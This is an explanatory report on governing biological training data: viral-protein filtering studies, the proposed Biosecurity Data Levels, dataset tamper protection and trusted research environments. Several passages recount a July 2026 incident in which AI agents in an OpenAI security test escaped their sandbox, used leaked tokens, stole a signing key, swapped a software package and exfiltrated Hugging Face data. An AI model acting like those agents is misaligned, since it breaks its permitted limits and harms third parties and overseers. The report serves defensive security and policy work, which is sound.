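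The best evidence on how broad an exclusion has to be comes from Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues' *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026). They trained ESM-2-type models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. Wider filters removed proteins from all viruses that infect eukaryotes, then from all viruses, and then also the close relatives of viral proteins.

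Excluding viral proteins from training reduced performance on viral mutations more in larger models. From the smallest model size to the largest, correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but only 0.071 in the filtered ones. On other proteins, the gains were 0.232 and 0.231, respectively. Below 650 million parameters, exclusion made no statistically significant difference on viral mutations, so a developer who tests an exclusion on a very small model could wrongly conclude that it does nothing.

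The narrowest filter removed 0.11% of the sequences and the widest removed 4.8%, about 42 times as many. At 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised the model's perplexity on viral proteins by about 11% and the widest by about 17%. A developer could therefore get well over half of the widest filter's effect on perplexity by removing only 0.11% of the sequences. Neither filter measurably harmed the model's predictions for non-viral sequences. On a test of protein structure, the largest filtered models did slightly better on non-viral proteins than the unfiltered ones.

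The averages hide large differences between viral families. Among families with enough test data, one accounted for about 77% of the total loss in predicting sequences in the largest model trained without viral proteins. The same family supplied six of the 31 experiments on viral mutations and accounted for just over half of the average fall in correlation. It was also the only family for which the team could be confident that predictions had got worse. Two other families, with 14 experiments between them, showed almost no change. A red team checking an exclusion should therefore report results for each family separately, as it should for each kind of planted sample.

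Removing only some viral families from the training data made the models worse mainly on those families and left their performance on the rest about the same. This helps preserve a model's usefulness for ordinary virology, but it also means that excluding some families does little to limit what the model can do with a family left off the list.

The study is limited because the team trained each model only once, used a single design known to perform poorly on viral proteins, and measured predictions instead of the ability to cause harm. No accepted method exists for estimating how much a fall in correlation reduces risk. Maiwald and colleagues found that later fine-tuning on the withheld kinds of data restored much of the lost ability, so they suggest also controlling access to the models or the data.

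### The Biosecurity Data Level proposal

Until now, each developer has decided alone what to exclude. In February 2026, researchers proposed a common system for grading biological data in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), defines five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from the data.

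| Level | What a model could learn |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as the range of hosts a virus can infect, in families that could cause pandemics in animals |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as how easily a virus spreads and how severe its disease is, in families likely to infect humans |
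| BDL-4 | What makes a variant spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains, in families likely to cause human pandemics |

The names are modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated. The level depends on the kind of data as well as on the virus. An influenza genome from a patient would be BDL-1 by itself. It would probably be BDL-3 if it were linked to measurements of how easily that strain spreads, and BDL-4 if the strain also spread better than known natural ones. BDL-0 data would stay open, and each higher level would bring stricter controls on who may use the data and where.

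#### The assumption about functional data

The upper levels are based on the assumption that functional data, meaning measurements of what a sequence does, contributes most to dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues reason that so much happens in cells and whole organisms between a genome and an outbreak that a model could hardly predict from the genome alone how a virus spreads, so someone has to measure it. If they are right, society can leave most sequences fairly accessible and concentrate restrictions on a much smaller body of laboratory results.

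They acknowledge that they may be wrong. Several existing models predict from sequences alone how well viruses function, and the framework would need revision if models can generalise far enough from large amounts of sequence data. The work of Maiwald's team gives this doubt some support. Their unfiltered models were trained only on sequences, but the larger ones were better at predicting the measured effects of mutations on viral proteins. However, the effect of a mutation on one protein is much easier to predict than the spread of a disease.

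The exclusion experiments mostly removed sequences and structures, which the proposal puts at BDL-1. They are reasonable evidence that such data matters for tasks on viruses, but they do not settle whether the assumption behind BDL-3 and BDL-4 is correct. To test that assumption, researchers would have to train matching models with and without functional data and compare what they can do. Bloomfield and colleagues call for systematic experiments of this kind and describe their levels as hypotheses.

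#### Who would decide

The proposal covers only newly created data. Jaime Yassif, writing for the security non-profit NTI, explains that trying to remove information that is already public would probably be futile and could harm research and public health systems that depend on it. She adds that most of the data needed to train future biological models does not exist yet. Controls on new data could limit what later models learn, but developers could still train models on existing data, and Maiwald and colleagues note that most of the data relevant to protein models is already public.

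Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write rules on which viral families, traits and quantities of data belong at each level. A scientist would classify a planned dataset before collecting it, ideally with a simple tool from the Board, and an institutional or regional committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. The Board would itself review the most worrying kinds of experiment. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

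These arrangements respond to failures of earlier oversight. Committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, have taken months to decide who may use human genetic data, and scientists have found it difficult or impossible to appeal. Many US rules on risky research apply only to those who take government money, but the Board's would also apply to private companies. Because the NIH both funds and oversees research, the proposal gives the decision to another body.

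Writing clear rules will be the hardest part. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing policy for requiring scientists to judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, because different people will judge this differently. Yet their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all begin with data "reasonably anticipated to enable an AI system" to learn something. They expect the Board to replace this wording with objective categories, but until it does, two careful scientists could put the same dataset at different levels.

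The framework also needs other countries to adopt similar rules, since open data crosses borders. Restricted data creates a further problem because, as *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out, outsiders cannot easily judge what a model can do if it was trained on a dataset that a company or state keeps to itself.

### The National Academies' objection

In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine doubt that anyone can draw the lines such a framework needs. They argue that researchers can rarely tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a given prediction. Researchers therefore cannot identify in advance which data to remove so that a model can no longer predict, say, what makes a virus more virulent, but can still predict that a harmless virus used to carry a vaccine will stay harmless.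 The Academies consider the main alternative, excluding large swaths of data, impractical and more likely to hinder research, because the best models draw on all the data available.

One of the objection's two claims, that a model needs all the data, looks too strong, at least for protein models of the sizes tested so far. ESM3-open and the models in Maiwald's study performed almost as well on non-viral proteins after their developers removed viral proteins from the training data. A laboratory that designs industrial enzymes would probably notice no difference if it used a filtered model.

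The experiments support the Academies' claim that nobody can separate the risky data from the useful data. None of them removed a dangerous ability while keeping a beneficial one for the same virus. They reduced everything the model could do with the excluded viruses, including the predictions that a vaccine designer would want. Even removing 0.11% of a protein database may take out most of the data relevant to someone who studies human viruses.

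Supporters of BDLs can accept this and still defend the proposal, because it would restrict access to data instead of deleting it. A vaccine laboratory could apply for access and train a model on all the data. The dispute is then about how burdensome applying would be and how many useful projects it would deter. A large institute with a compliance office could handle that burden more easily than a small laboratory, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues want public money for shared secure computing. They also argue that an orderly system is better than restrictions that governments might improvise after a scare.

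The Academies instead recommend that federal agencies treat high-quality biological databases as strategic assets, fund public datasets suited to AI, and keep good records of provenance. Those records would be useful under either policy, since a Board could not enforce a grading on data of unknown origin.

### The early months of COVID-19

Limits on pathogen data are hardest to justify during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post that otherwise supports the proposal, considers how it would have worked in January 2020. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how its proteins worked, and Moderna and BioNTech used the results to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.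 Much of that work linked the virus's sequence to its behaviour, so it might have fallen under BDL-3 or even BDL-4.

The *Science* paper already suggests that expert panels could lift restrictions during an outbreak, and the companion paper says that policymakers should remove them for any pathogen causing a "significant and ongoing disease outbreak". But in early January 2020 nobody knew how significant the outbreak would be. A panel would have had to decide without knowing this, and it might not even have met yet. The blog post concludes that an exemption has to work quickly and must not depend on committee deliberation.

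Supporters respond to worries about the burden of restrictions mainly by saying that the rules would cover only a narrow band of data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that they want most biological data to stay open. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of the proposal's leading authors, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post the riskiest data where it is impossible to track who downloads it. This is a fair answer for most of biology in ordinary years, but it is less reassuring for a new virus. Limiting the rules to new data protects existing research, but all data on a new virus is new, so the restrictions would fall entirely on the information scientists most urgently need.

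An exemption that took effect automatically when health authorities reported an unknown disease would avoid the delay. But nobody can recall data once it is on the open web, so a panel that reimposed the limits later could protect only what scientists had not yet published. Early in an outbreak, the risk of releasing the data may well be worth taking, because vaccine designers need it at once and a malicious group would gain less from a virus that is already spreading. The case for exempting experiments on how the virus might become worse is weaker, and a Board could treat those separately.

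### What developers and institutions have adopted

In the clearest examples of exclusion, the developers of ESM3-open and Evo 2 voluntarily left out data, though they made different choices about what to omit. The Arc Institute also published Evo 2's training dataset, which omits the viruses excluded from the model's training. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an article on the model's first year, reports more than 48,000 downloads. Anyone who trains on the unaltered dataset also adopts the exclusion.

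Support for a shared standard is broad but general. More than 100 researchers endorsed a statement issued after a 2025 conference marking the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the statement as supporting data controls, and Yassif, who signed it, says it called for a wide range of measures. Axios overstates this support by reporting that the researchers endorsed the framework, because the statement came earlier and did not approve the five levels.

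In February 2026, Pannu told Axios that developers had no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks and were making their best guess. On 24 March, a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026) still described the framework as proposed. The White House's Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to train AI systems on very large scientific datasets to speed up research. This gives agencies a reason to release more data, though they could still grade it first.

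Public databases already restrict some biological data, mostly to protect patients. Researchers need a committee's approval to use the NIH's database of human genetic studies. The NIH's All of Us programme, which collects health data from volunteers, lets approved researchers build models inside its own computing environment but not take them out. According to the National Academies, these policies barely address the dangers of sharing data on viruses or bacteria. The NIH has long recognised this concern, however. Its 2003 data-sharing policy required applicants for large grants to plan how they would share their results, but allowed them to request an exemption on grounds of biosafety or national security.

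That precedent matters because Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the NIH or similar agencies abroad issue a first version of the rules if Congress is slow to act. The NIH did the same for research on human subjects before there was a law. An agency's rules would apply only to the scientists it funds.

Other organisations are working on access to the models. Yassif reports that CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, manages access to its AI work, and that NTI has published a framework with different levels of access for different biological models. NTI plans to define the risk tiers for those models next. Yassif says it is still an open question whether controls on data should cover only human pathogens or a broader range of biology.

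## Keeping stored datasets from being altered

The checks described so far examine a dataset at one moment. Weeks may pass between a review and the training run, and anyone who can write to the files in that time can add poisoned data that the filters and reviewers will not see. Protecting stored files is ordinary computer security, so the methods are older and more dependable than poison detectors.

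*AI Data Security* (2025) collects many of these methods. It is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

### Who can write to the files

Most people and programs that use a dataset only need to read it. A crawler has to add new files but has no reason to change old ones, and a filter can read one version and write its results somewhere else. Each account proves its identity to the storage service with a credential, such as a password or a token (a long random string sent with each request). If every account has only the permissions it needs, someone who steals the training job's credentials can copy the data but can't poison it.

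In practice, people create tokens with too much access and leave them where others can find them. In one case in July 2026, AI agents in an internal security test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. In a technical report published that August, OpenAI said that one agent had found 14 valid user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. The tokens belonged to accounts with write access to the platform. Somebody had probably uploaded them by mistake, along with other text.

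Anyone who finds such a token can act as the account's owner, and the host's records will show any change under the owner's name. Tokens usually have a recognisable format, so a red team that has already indexed a dataset to look for poison can search it for leaked tokens too.

An owner can limit the damage from a stolen access token by restricting each token to particular datasets. Hugging Face recommended such fine-grained tokens in 2024 after an intruder may have read secrets that some users had stored on its platform, according to Dataconomy's *HuggingFace was hacked* (2024).

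Owners can also make tokens expire. A token that lasts an hour will usually be useless by the time a stranger finds it in a public file. But expiry does little against a fast intruder. *Every credential was a read*, an analysis of the July intrusion by the security company Delinea, reports that an agent opened an internal database with a permanent password six minutes after taking control of a machine, so a one-hour password would still have worked. Narrow permissions help however fast the intruder is. OpenAI reports that another agent obtained a server's temporary credentials and could read information about that server, but the system blocked its attempts to read more widely.

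### Versions and logs

Some attackers will get write access anyway, so a developer also needs to be able to undo changes. A storage service can save every change as a new version instead of overwriting the file. An attacker can then add a bad version but can't destroy the good one, as long as only a different account can delete versions. The training job has to request the reviewed version by its identifier, because the latest version would be the attacker's.

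The NSA and its partners recommend a signed, append-only database where feasible, with each lasting change stored as a new entry. They accept that developers may need to delete old material that is no longer relevant. Illegal images and hazardous papers are a stronger reason to allow deletion, since a strictly append-only database would keep a copy of everything a cleanup removed. A reasonable compromise is to require two people to approve each deletion and to log the deletion without keeping the content.

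A log records which account changed what, and when. It is trustworthy only if those accounts can't edit it. After an incident, the log can spare a developer a lot of retraining. For example, if a file changed on 3 March, models that finished training on 1 March are unaffected.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. The exact fingerprints that LAION compared with lists of known abuse images are hashes of this kind. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters for a file of any size, and the smallest edit changes the result completely. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop to the sentence changes the beginning to ef537f25.

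The chance that an altered file has the same SHA-256 hash by accident is one in 2²⁵⁶, or about one in 10⁷⁷. A dishonest supplier could instead prepare a harmless file and a poisoned one with the same hash, then swap them after the review. Finding such a pair would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts with SHA-256, far more than any computer can make. An ordinary laptop can find one for MD5, an older function, so a developer shouldn't rely on MD5 here.

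A program can hash each file in a dataset, then hash those hashes in pairs, and repeat the pairing until one hash remains. If any file changes, the final hash changes too. Someone who has the final hash for a dataset of 1,048,576 files can check one file using only 20 other hashes, one from each round of pairing, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

Suppose a developer buys a fine-tuning dataset of 100,000 samples from a contractor who has hidden 60 poisoned samples in it. The reviewers miss them.

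| Day | Event | Poisoned samples | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Reviewers approve the file and record its hash | 60 | A |
| Wednesday | An intruder adds 90 poisoned samples | 150 | B |
| Friday morning | The training job finds B instead of A and stops | 150 | B |
| Friday afternoon | The developer restores Monday's version, and training starts | 60 | A |

A matching hash proves that the file is the one the reviewers saw, so it can't be better evidence of safety than their review was. If the reviewers missed 60 poisoned samples, the hash still matches and the model trains on them. The fine-tuning results of Souly and colleagues suggest that 60 could be enough for a backdoor.

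The training job should compute the hash from the data it loads for training. If it checks the file and reads it again later, an intruder could change the file in between.

Requesting files by hash also protects against substitution. During the July incident, agents replaced a trusted software package in one of OpenAI's caches with their own package under the same name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other program had used the substitute. A program that checked the package against the original's hash would have rejected it.

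#### Protecting the hash itself

If the recorded hash is stored beside the file, an intruder who can change one can probably change both. A digital signature solves this because nobody can forge it without the reviewer's private key. The reviewer signs the hash with that key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The NSA and its partners recommend signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign the revision, using signature methods that should withstand future quantum computers.

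A signature identifies who approved a file, but that person may have been careless or dishonest. Signatures are also reliable only if the private key is kept off the machines it protects. In the July incident, agents stole a signing key from an OpenAI server and used it to forge administrator credentials, which the server accepted.

Legitimate processing also changes a dataset's hash. Every step of a pipeline like Olmo's alters the files, so the hash of the raw crawl can't be used to check the filtered version. The developer has to record a new hash after each step, along with the hash of the input and the version of the program that processed it. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, an auditor can rerun the step and compare hashes. This is harder when a language model rewrites the text, because its output can vary between runs. The auditor may then have to rely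 on signatures and logs for that step.

### What the cloud provider secures

Developers usually keep large datasets on a cloud provider's computers and divide the security work with the provider. The usual arrangement, called shared responsibility, looks roughly like this:

| | Provider | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Protects the buildings, machines and storage software | Decides which accounts can write |
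| Credentials | Issues and checks them | Keeps them secret, restricts them and revokes them |
| Versions and logs | Offers the features | Switches them on and reads the logs |
| Contents | Stores whatever the customer uploads | Checks for poison and hazardous data |

A stranger can therefore edit a customer's dataset through a setting the customer chose, even if the provider does all its work properly. According to the NSA guidance, whoever acquires data must protect it against insiders and intruders from the moment it enters their systems. Customer identity checks don't change this, since a provider can know who a customer is but not that the customer has leaked a token.

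This division of responsibility can leave outsiders exposed. In July, agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online without requiring a login, and used it to attack Hugging Face. Modal told OpenAI that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way", and under the usual division, securing the application was the customer's job. But Hugging Face had no say in how the customer configured it.

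Permissions also fail to protect datasets when the host's own programs have wide access. Hosts process uploaded datasets automatically, for example to display previews. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says an intrusion began in the company's data-processing pipeline. Customers could not have prevented this by choosing better permissions.

Stored data can end up under a stranger's control even when permissions work as designed. Prompt Risk DB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, an unofficial copy of a case study, describes a researcher who registered an organisation on the platform under a company's name. Employees joined it and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read and change.

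### Whether the July intrusion altered datasets

OpenAI reports that the agents copied rows from private datasets, downloaded private archives, including one of 731 megabytes, and placed some of the material in public repositories. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which lists five datasets as the customer content accessed. The datasets' names and files suggested a connection to the security tests the agents were trying to solve.

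There is no published evidence that the agents altered the samples in anyone's existing dataset. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. Delinea reports that Hugging Face also checked the internal database's log for the whole period and found no writes from the compromised machines. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* reports that network restrictions blocked the agents from connecting to the platform's main database.

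However, the agents had write access, which they used to create new datasets and to repurpose a public dataset repository to store an encrypted copy of private data. They added files to that repository rather than changing samples, but a developer whose program downloads everything in the latest version of a repository would have received the added files.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI conducting an outside review of the agents' conduct for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The evidence about stored files still comes mainly from the two companies' own records. The review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gives its period as 26 June to 13 July, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked the reviewers to cover only 7 to 13 July.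 Neither period includes 26 May, when agents in a separate OpenAI run used exposed tokens to write to Hugging Face repositories. OpenAI has no evidence connecting the May event to the later one.

Anyone who recorded a dataset's hash before May can check whether the files have changed by comparing it with a hash of the current files, rather than relying on company statements.

Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines, and replaced the stolen credentials. It tightened its rules on what may run in its clusters and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. It advised all users to replace their tokens and review recent account activity. OpenAI restricted network access from its research systems, required stronger isolation for risky tests, and expanded its monitoring of agents. It is also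 strengthening its filters for synthetic training data that could teach a model bad behaviour.

### Testing the controls

A red team can test write controls without touching real data by creating a harmless file in the same storage, under the same permissions as the dataset, and trying to change it. The dataset's owner has to agree in writing to which accounts and systems the team may use, when it will work, who can stop the test, and what the team must leave alone. If the test could affect the provider's systems, the provider has to agree too. Automated testers need network limits that they can't remove, since the July intrusion started as an authorised test.

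The test then proceeds in four steps:

1. The team tries to change the file from accounts that should fail, such as a read-only account, a former employee's account and an expired token.
2. If every attempt fails, an authorised person makes an unannounced change so that the team can test the remaining controls.
3. The team records when an alarm sounds, when somebody acts on it, and whether a trial training job refuses the changed file.
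4. The staff who would handle a real incident restore the earlier version, and the team compares its hash with the recorded one.

Testers learn more by trying to alter a dataset from different kinds of account than by repeating the attempt from the same one, because an account's permissions normally produce the same result each time. The accounts tested should include those of automated services, which often have more access than any employee and which people tend not to think of as users.

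If a program verifies the hashes every T hours, a change made at a random moment will go undetected for T/2 hours on average, or 12 hours with a daily check. That delay is acceptable if the training job also verifies its own data, because it won't load the altered file. Without that second check, the developer could train a model on altered data before the scheduled check detects the change.

An alert helps only if someone acts on it. On 26 June, agents created unauthorised administrator accounts on an OpenAI server that stored software packages. A monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity the next day. Staff traced the activity to a security test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Responders found an unauthorised account on 5 July, after the server had failed. A red team that recorded only the time of the first alert would have rated this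 system well despite the inadequate response.

Restoring the file is worth testing separately. A team may find that the old version has expired, that nobody on duty has permission to restore it, or that copying back many terabytes takes days.

### Official guidance and legal duties

The NSA guidance is voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) addresses it particularly to defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Besides hashes, signatures and access controls, the agencies recommend checking a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting it, and signing it on arrival. They also suggest that buyers consider requiring a formal certificate from suppliers of datasets and models. The certificate would cover only known compromised data. The contractor in the example could therefore honestly obtain one if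 nobody else had discovered the 60 samples, unless the contractor's own knowledge of them counts.

Some of the advice suits a hospital or a bank better than a developer of large language models. The agencies recommend using only authoritative sources as far as possible, which is hardly possible for a developer who trains on a web crawl. They also say that developers should not store suspicious data. Keeping an access-restricted copy of poisoned data outside the training system would be more useful, because investigators need an example to search for the rest of the poison.

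The legal duties in Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 10 requires developers to manage the origin, collection and preparation of training data. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Article 15(5) requires protection against unauthorised people who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

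These duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed the Act's original dates of August 2026 and August 2027, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate.

Neither article requires hashes or fixed versions, though a developer who keeps them will find it easier to show which data a system was trained on and who changed that data. Article 10 also does little to keep out hazardous data, because a paper on how a virus spreads can be free of errors and, for a medical system, highly relevant.

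## Controlling who may use restricted data in the cloud

Write permissions and hashes keep strangers from altering a dataset, but anyone who can read it can usually also copy it. This doesn't matter for most data, though a single download to a private computer would end the host's control over the small part of biological data that the BDL proposal would restrict. At its upper levels, the proposal therefore relies on trusted research environments (TREs), which are secured computing environments where approved users run their code on the data and can take out only results that have been checked.

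Health researchers already work this way, and Bloomfield and colleagues cite two examples: OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing health records in England, and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States. The request described below is hypothetical, because nobody yet has the authority to assign BDL grades, but most of its steps resemble something an existing database does.

### One request from start to finish

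Suppose a university virologist wants to train a model on measurements of how easily different influenza strains spread, hoping it will help choose strains for vaccines. These data would probably be BDL-3. A data host, perhaps a public institute, decides who gets access to them and rents computers from a cloud provider.

The host first checks the researcher's identity, for example by looking at her passport on a video call, and gives her a login that needs a physical key as well as a password. It then asks her university to confirm that she works there, and reviews what she wants to do, including whether she could manage with less data. Bloomfield and colleagues would have the environment hold only the variables that a project needs. They would also prefer summaries, such as counts of short letter combinations, to full sequences where summaries are enough, though they may not be enough for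 her project.

If the host approves, the applicant and her university sign an agreement that limits her to the stated project and forbids dangerous uses. Some environments also require new users to take a course on biosecurity and on what they may disclose.

She then works on an isolated virtual machine. Nobody can connect to it from the open internet, and she can install only approved software. Some environments keep a public log of every job run on the real data.

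When a researcher wants to take results out of the cloud, a checker reads them first. A table of averages or a chart will normally pass. The checker should stop a list of dangerous sequences, a laboratory protocol, or advice on making a strain spread better. Existing checkers mostly look for details that could identify a patient, so they would need new training or help from a biologist. A red team can measure how well they do by planting samples in result files.

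The checker then releases the results or refuses to. Bloomfield and colleagues want fixed deadlines for access decisions and a right of appeal. It would make sense to extend both to refused results.

#### What the cloud provider can see

The provider sees much less of this than the host does. The details depend on the contract and the settings, but a typical division looks like this:

| Step | What the provider can see | What stays hidden from it |
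|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Login times and network addresses, if it runs the login service | Identity documents that the host keeps elsewhere |
| Purpose review and agreement | Usually nothing | What the project is for |
| Work in the environment | Which machines run, for how long, and how much data moves | The data and code, if the host encrypts them in memory too |
| Output check | The size and destination of the released file | What the file contains and why the checker approved it |

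Encryption normally protects data on a disk or in transit. A processor has to decrypt the data to compute with it, so an administrator with enough access to the machine could in principle read it then. Confidential computing prevents this by processing the data in hardware-protected memory that even the provider's administrators can't read.

This protects the data from the provider's staff, but it also makes it harder for the provider to judge how customers use the data. Someone who sees 64 processors running for ten days can't tell whether a customer is training a model on influenza strains or film reviews. The provider has the same problem, to a lesser degree, with any customer who rents machines without a TRE and encrypts the files before uploading them. A provider can check who its customers are and measure how much computing they use, but only the host can check what they do with restricted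 data.

### Matching controls to tiers

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest which controls belong at each level. Each level from BDL-2 up adds to the one below it.

| Level | Access | Technical controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Managed access | Audit logs, anomaly detection, rate limits, risk scores, a record of each user's stated intent |
| BDL-2 | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, anomaly detection across institutions, watermarks |
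| BDL-3 | Approval of each use | A TRE with confidential computing, decoy records, risk scores in real time, checks on how a user types and moves the cursor |
| BDL-4 | Screening in advance | A TRE that also records provenance, uses facial recognition, and trains shared misuse detectors across institutions |

They call this an initial effort, and nobody has tested all the controls together on pathogen data. Some are routine in computer security, while others barely work yet.

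An audit log for restricted data has to record who read each file as well as who changed it. After a theft, the log can show which account read the stolen records, though it can't prevent the theft. It has to cover every tool and storage system that handles the data, and Bloomfield and colleagues note that institutions often resist the administrative work.

A rate limit caps how much data one account can fetch in a given time. With a limit of 5,000 records a day, copying a dataset of two million records would take 400 days. Someone with 20 accounts could do it in 20 days, so the limit depends on identity checks that keep one person from opening many accounts. Rate limits also suit people who look up a few records better than people who train models, who usually need the whole dataset at once. This is a good reason to have them train inside a TRE, where they can use all the data without taking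 a copy away.

Anomaly detection flags unusual behaviour, such as a surge in downloads, a login from an unexpected country, or heavy use in the week before someone leaves their job. It uses only activity logs, so the host doesn't have to read anyone's work. Its false alarms are easier to handle than those of a detector for poisoned documents, because a database has far fewer users than a web crawl has pages. For illustration, suppose 10 of 10,000 users are stealing data, and each month the detector flags 80% of them and 1% of everybody else. Only 8 of about 108 alerts would be real, but one person could investigate them all. The host needs to know what normal use looks like before it can set a threshold for alerts, and Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that red teams could help supply that baseline.

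A thief who takes a little data from each of several databases may look like a normal user in each database's logs. If institutions shared their logs, they would reveal the pattern but also expose what scientists are working on. In federated learning, each institution trains a common detector on its own logs and shares only the changes to the detector. The institutions would still have to agree on compatible systems and on who oversees them.

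Decoy records are fakes that no legitimate project should need, so opening one raises an alarm. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest records that look realistic but contain a subtle biological impossibility, such as a protein that could not fold. They warn that a scientist might use one by accident. Decoys in training data cause two more problems: a program that reads the whole dataset will set off every alarm, and the model may learn from the fakes. The host could avoid both by keeping decoys in folders that the approved project has no reason to open.

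A watermark is a hidden mark that identifies each user's copy of the data. In DNA, several three-letter combinations can stand for the same amino acid, so a host could use different combinations in each copy without changing the protein. If a copy leaked, the combinations would show whose it was. At present, editing the sequences can destroy the watermark, and someone might forge one to frame another user. The method would not work for data that consists only of protein sequences, because they have no interchangeable combinations.

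Bloomfield and colleagues are more pessimistic about confidential computing than about any other control. It needs specialised hardware that many academic researchers can't get. Keeping sensitive data masked throughout a research project is also an unsolved problem, and they say doing so "may be very difficult or impossible". A scientist usually has to look at some of the data to find out why an analysis failed.

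### When the model has to stay inside

The virologist will probably want to download her trained model. Its parameters are perhaps hundreds of millions of numbers, so nobody can check them as they would check a table. The model may have memorised some of the restricted measurements, as Llama 3.1 memorised a Russian news article. Even if it reproduces none of them, it may be able to predict which strains would spread more easily, and the data were restricted to prevent such predictions.

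In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) report one scientist's view that such tools are simply a condensed form of their training data. Some evidence supports this. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which some of them fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, which its developers had left out of its training data. The fine-tuned model predicted other human viruses better than the original did. It was also better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

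Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want TREs to bar the export of parameters from models trained on high-hazard data. Other scientists could still send these models questions and receive checked answers. The host would have to limit those answers too, since someone who collected enough of them could use them to train another model.

A ban on every such model may be broader than necessary. Maiwald and colleagues found that training on viral sequences made no statistically significant difference to predictions about viral mutations in models below 650 million parameters. A host could train a matching model without the restricted data and compare how well the two perform dangerous tasks. If they performed equally well, the data would have added little, and releasing the original model would be easier to defend. The comparison would require extra computing power and a good test of performance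 on those tasks, and the test itself may need protecting.

Restricting data could also make other models easier to release. If outsiders can't obtain the measurements needed to fine-tune a general protein model for harm, its developer has less reason to keep the model private. This argument assumes that functional data matters most, which remains untested.

### Two proposals for checking users

The BDL proposal mainly concerns data. Two other proposals from early 2026 cover the people who want to use biological AI models, and a data host could use ideas from both.

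Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for NTI, drawing on interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts. It sorts tools into four risk levels and allows easier access for people who use a tool through an API, which lets them send requests to a model without receiving its parameters.

| Risk level and example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
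| 1. Predicts whether proteins interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2. Learns from many kinds of sequence, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3. Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4. Learns from dangerous pathogens and new laboratory measurements | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

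At level 2, the host may only need to confirm the user's institutional email address. At level 3, the host checks a government identity document or calls the user, and looks for publications or other signs of work in science. At level 4, it also examines the project, for example by reading grant documents or contacting a colleague who knows the plans. For risky orders, suppliers of synthetic DNA often also ask for a biosafety officer's signature.

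The virologist's model would probably be at level 4. NTI's framework would still let her download it for a specific project under a licence that forbids sharing, whereas Bloomfield and colleagues would keep it in the TRE. A licence lets the developer hold someone responsible for a leak, but it can't undo the leak. Carter and Butchello mention protected hosting that prevents downloads as an option at levels 3 and 4. That should be the default for a model trained on BDL-3 or BDL-4 data.

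The other proposal borrows the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that banks use against money laundering. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that no program can yet reliably tell whether a new protein design is dangerous, so hosts should rely more on knowing who made it. Their system has three tiers:

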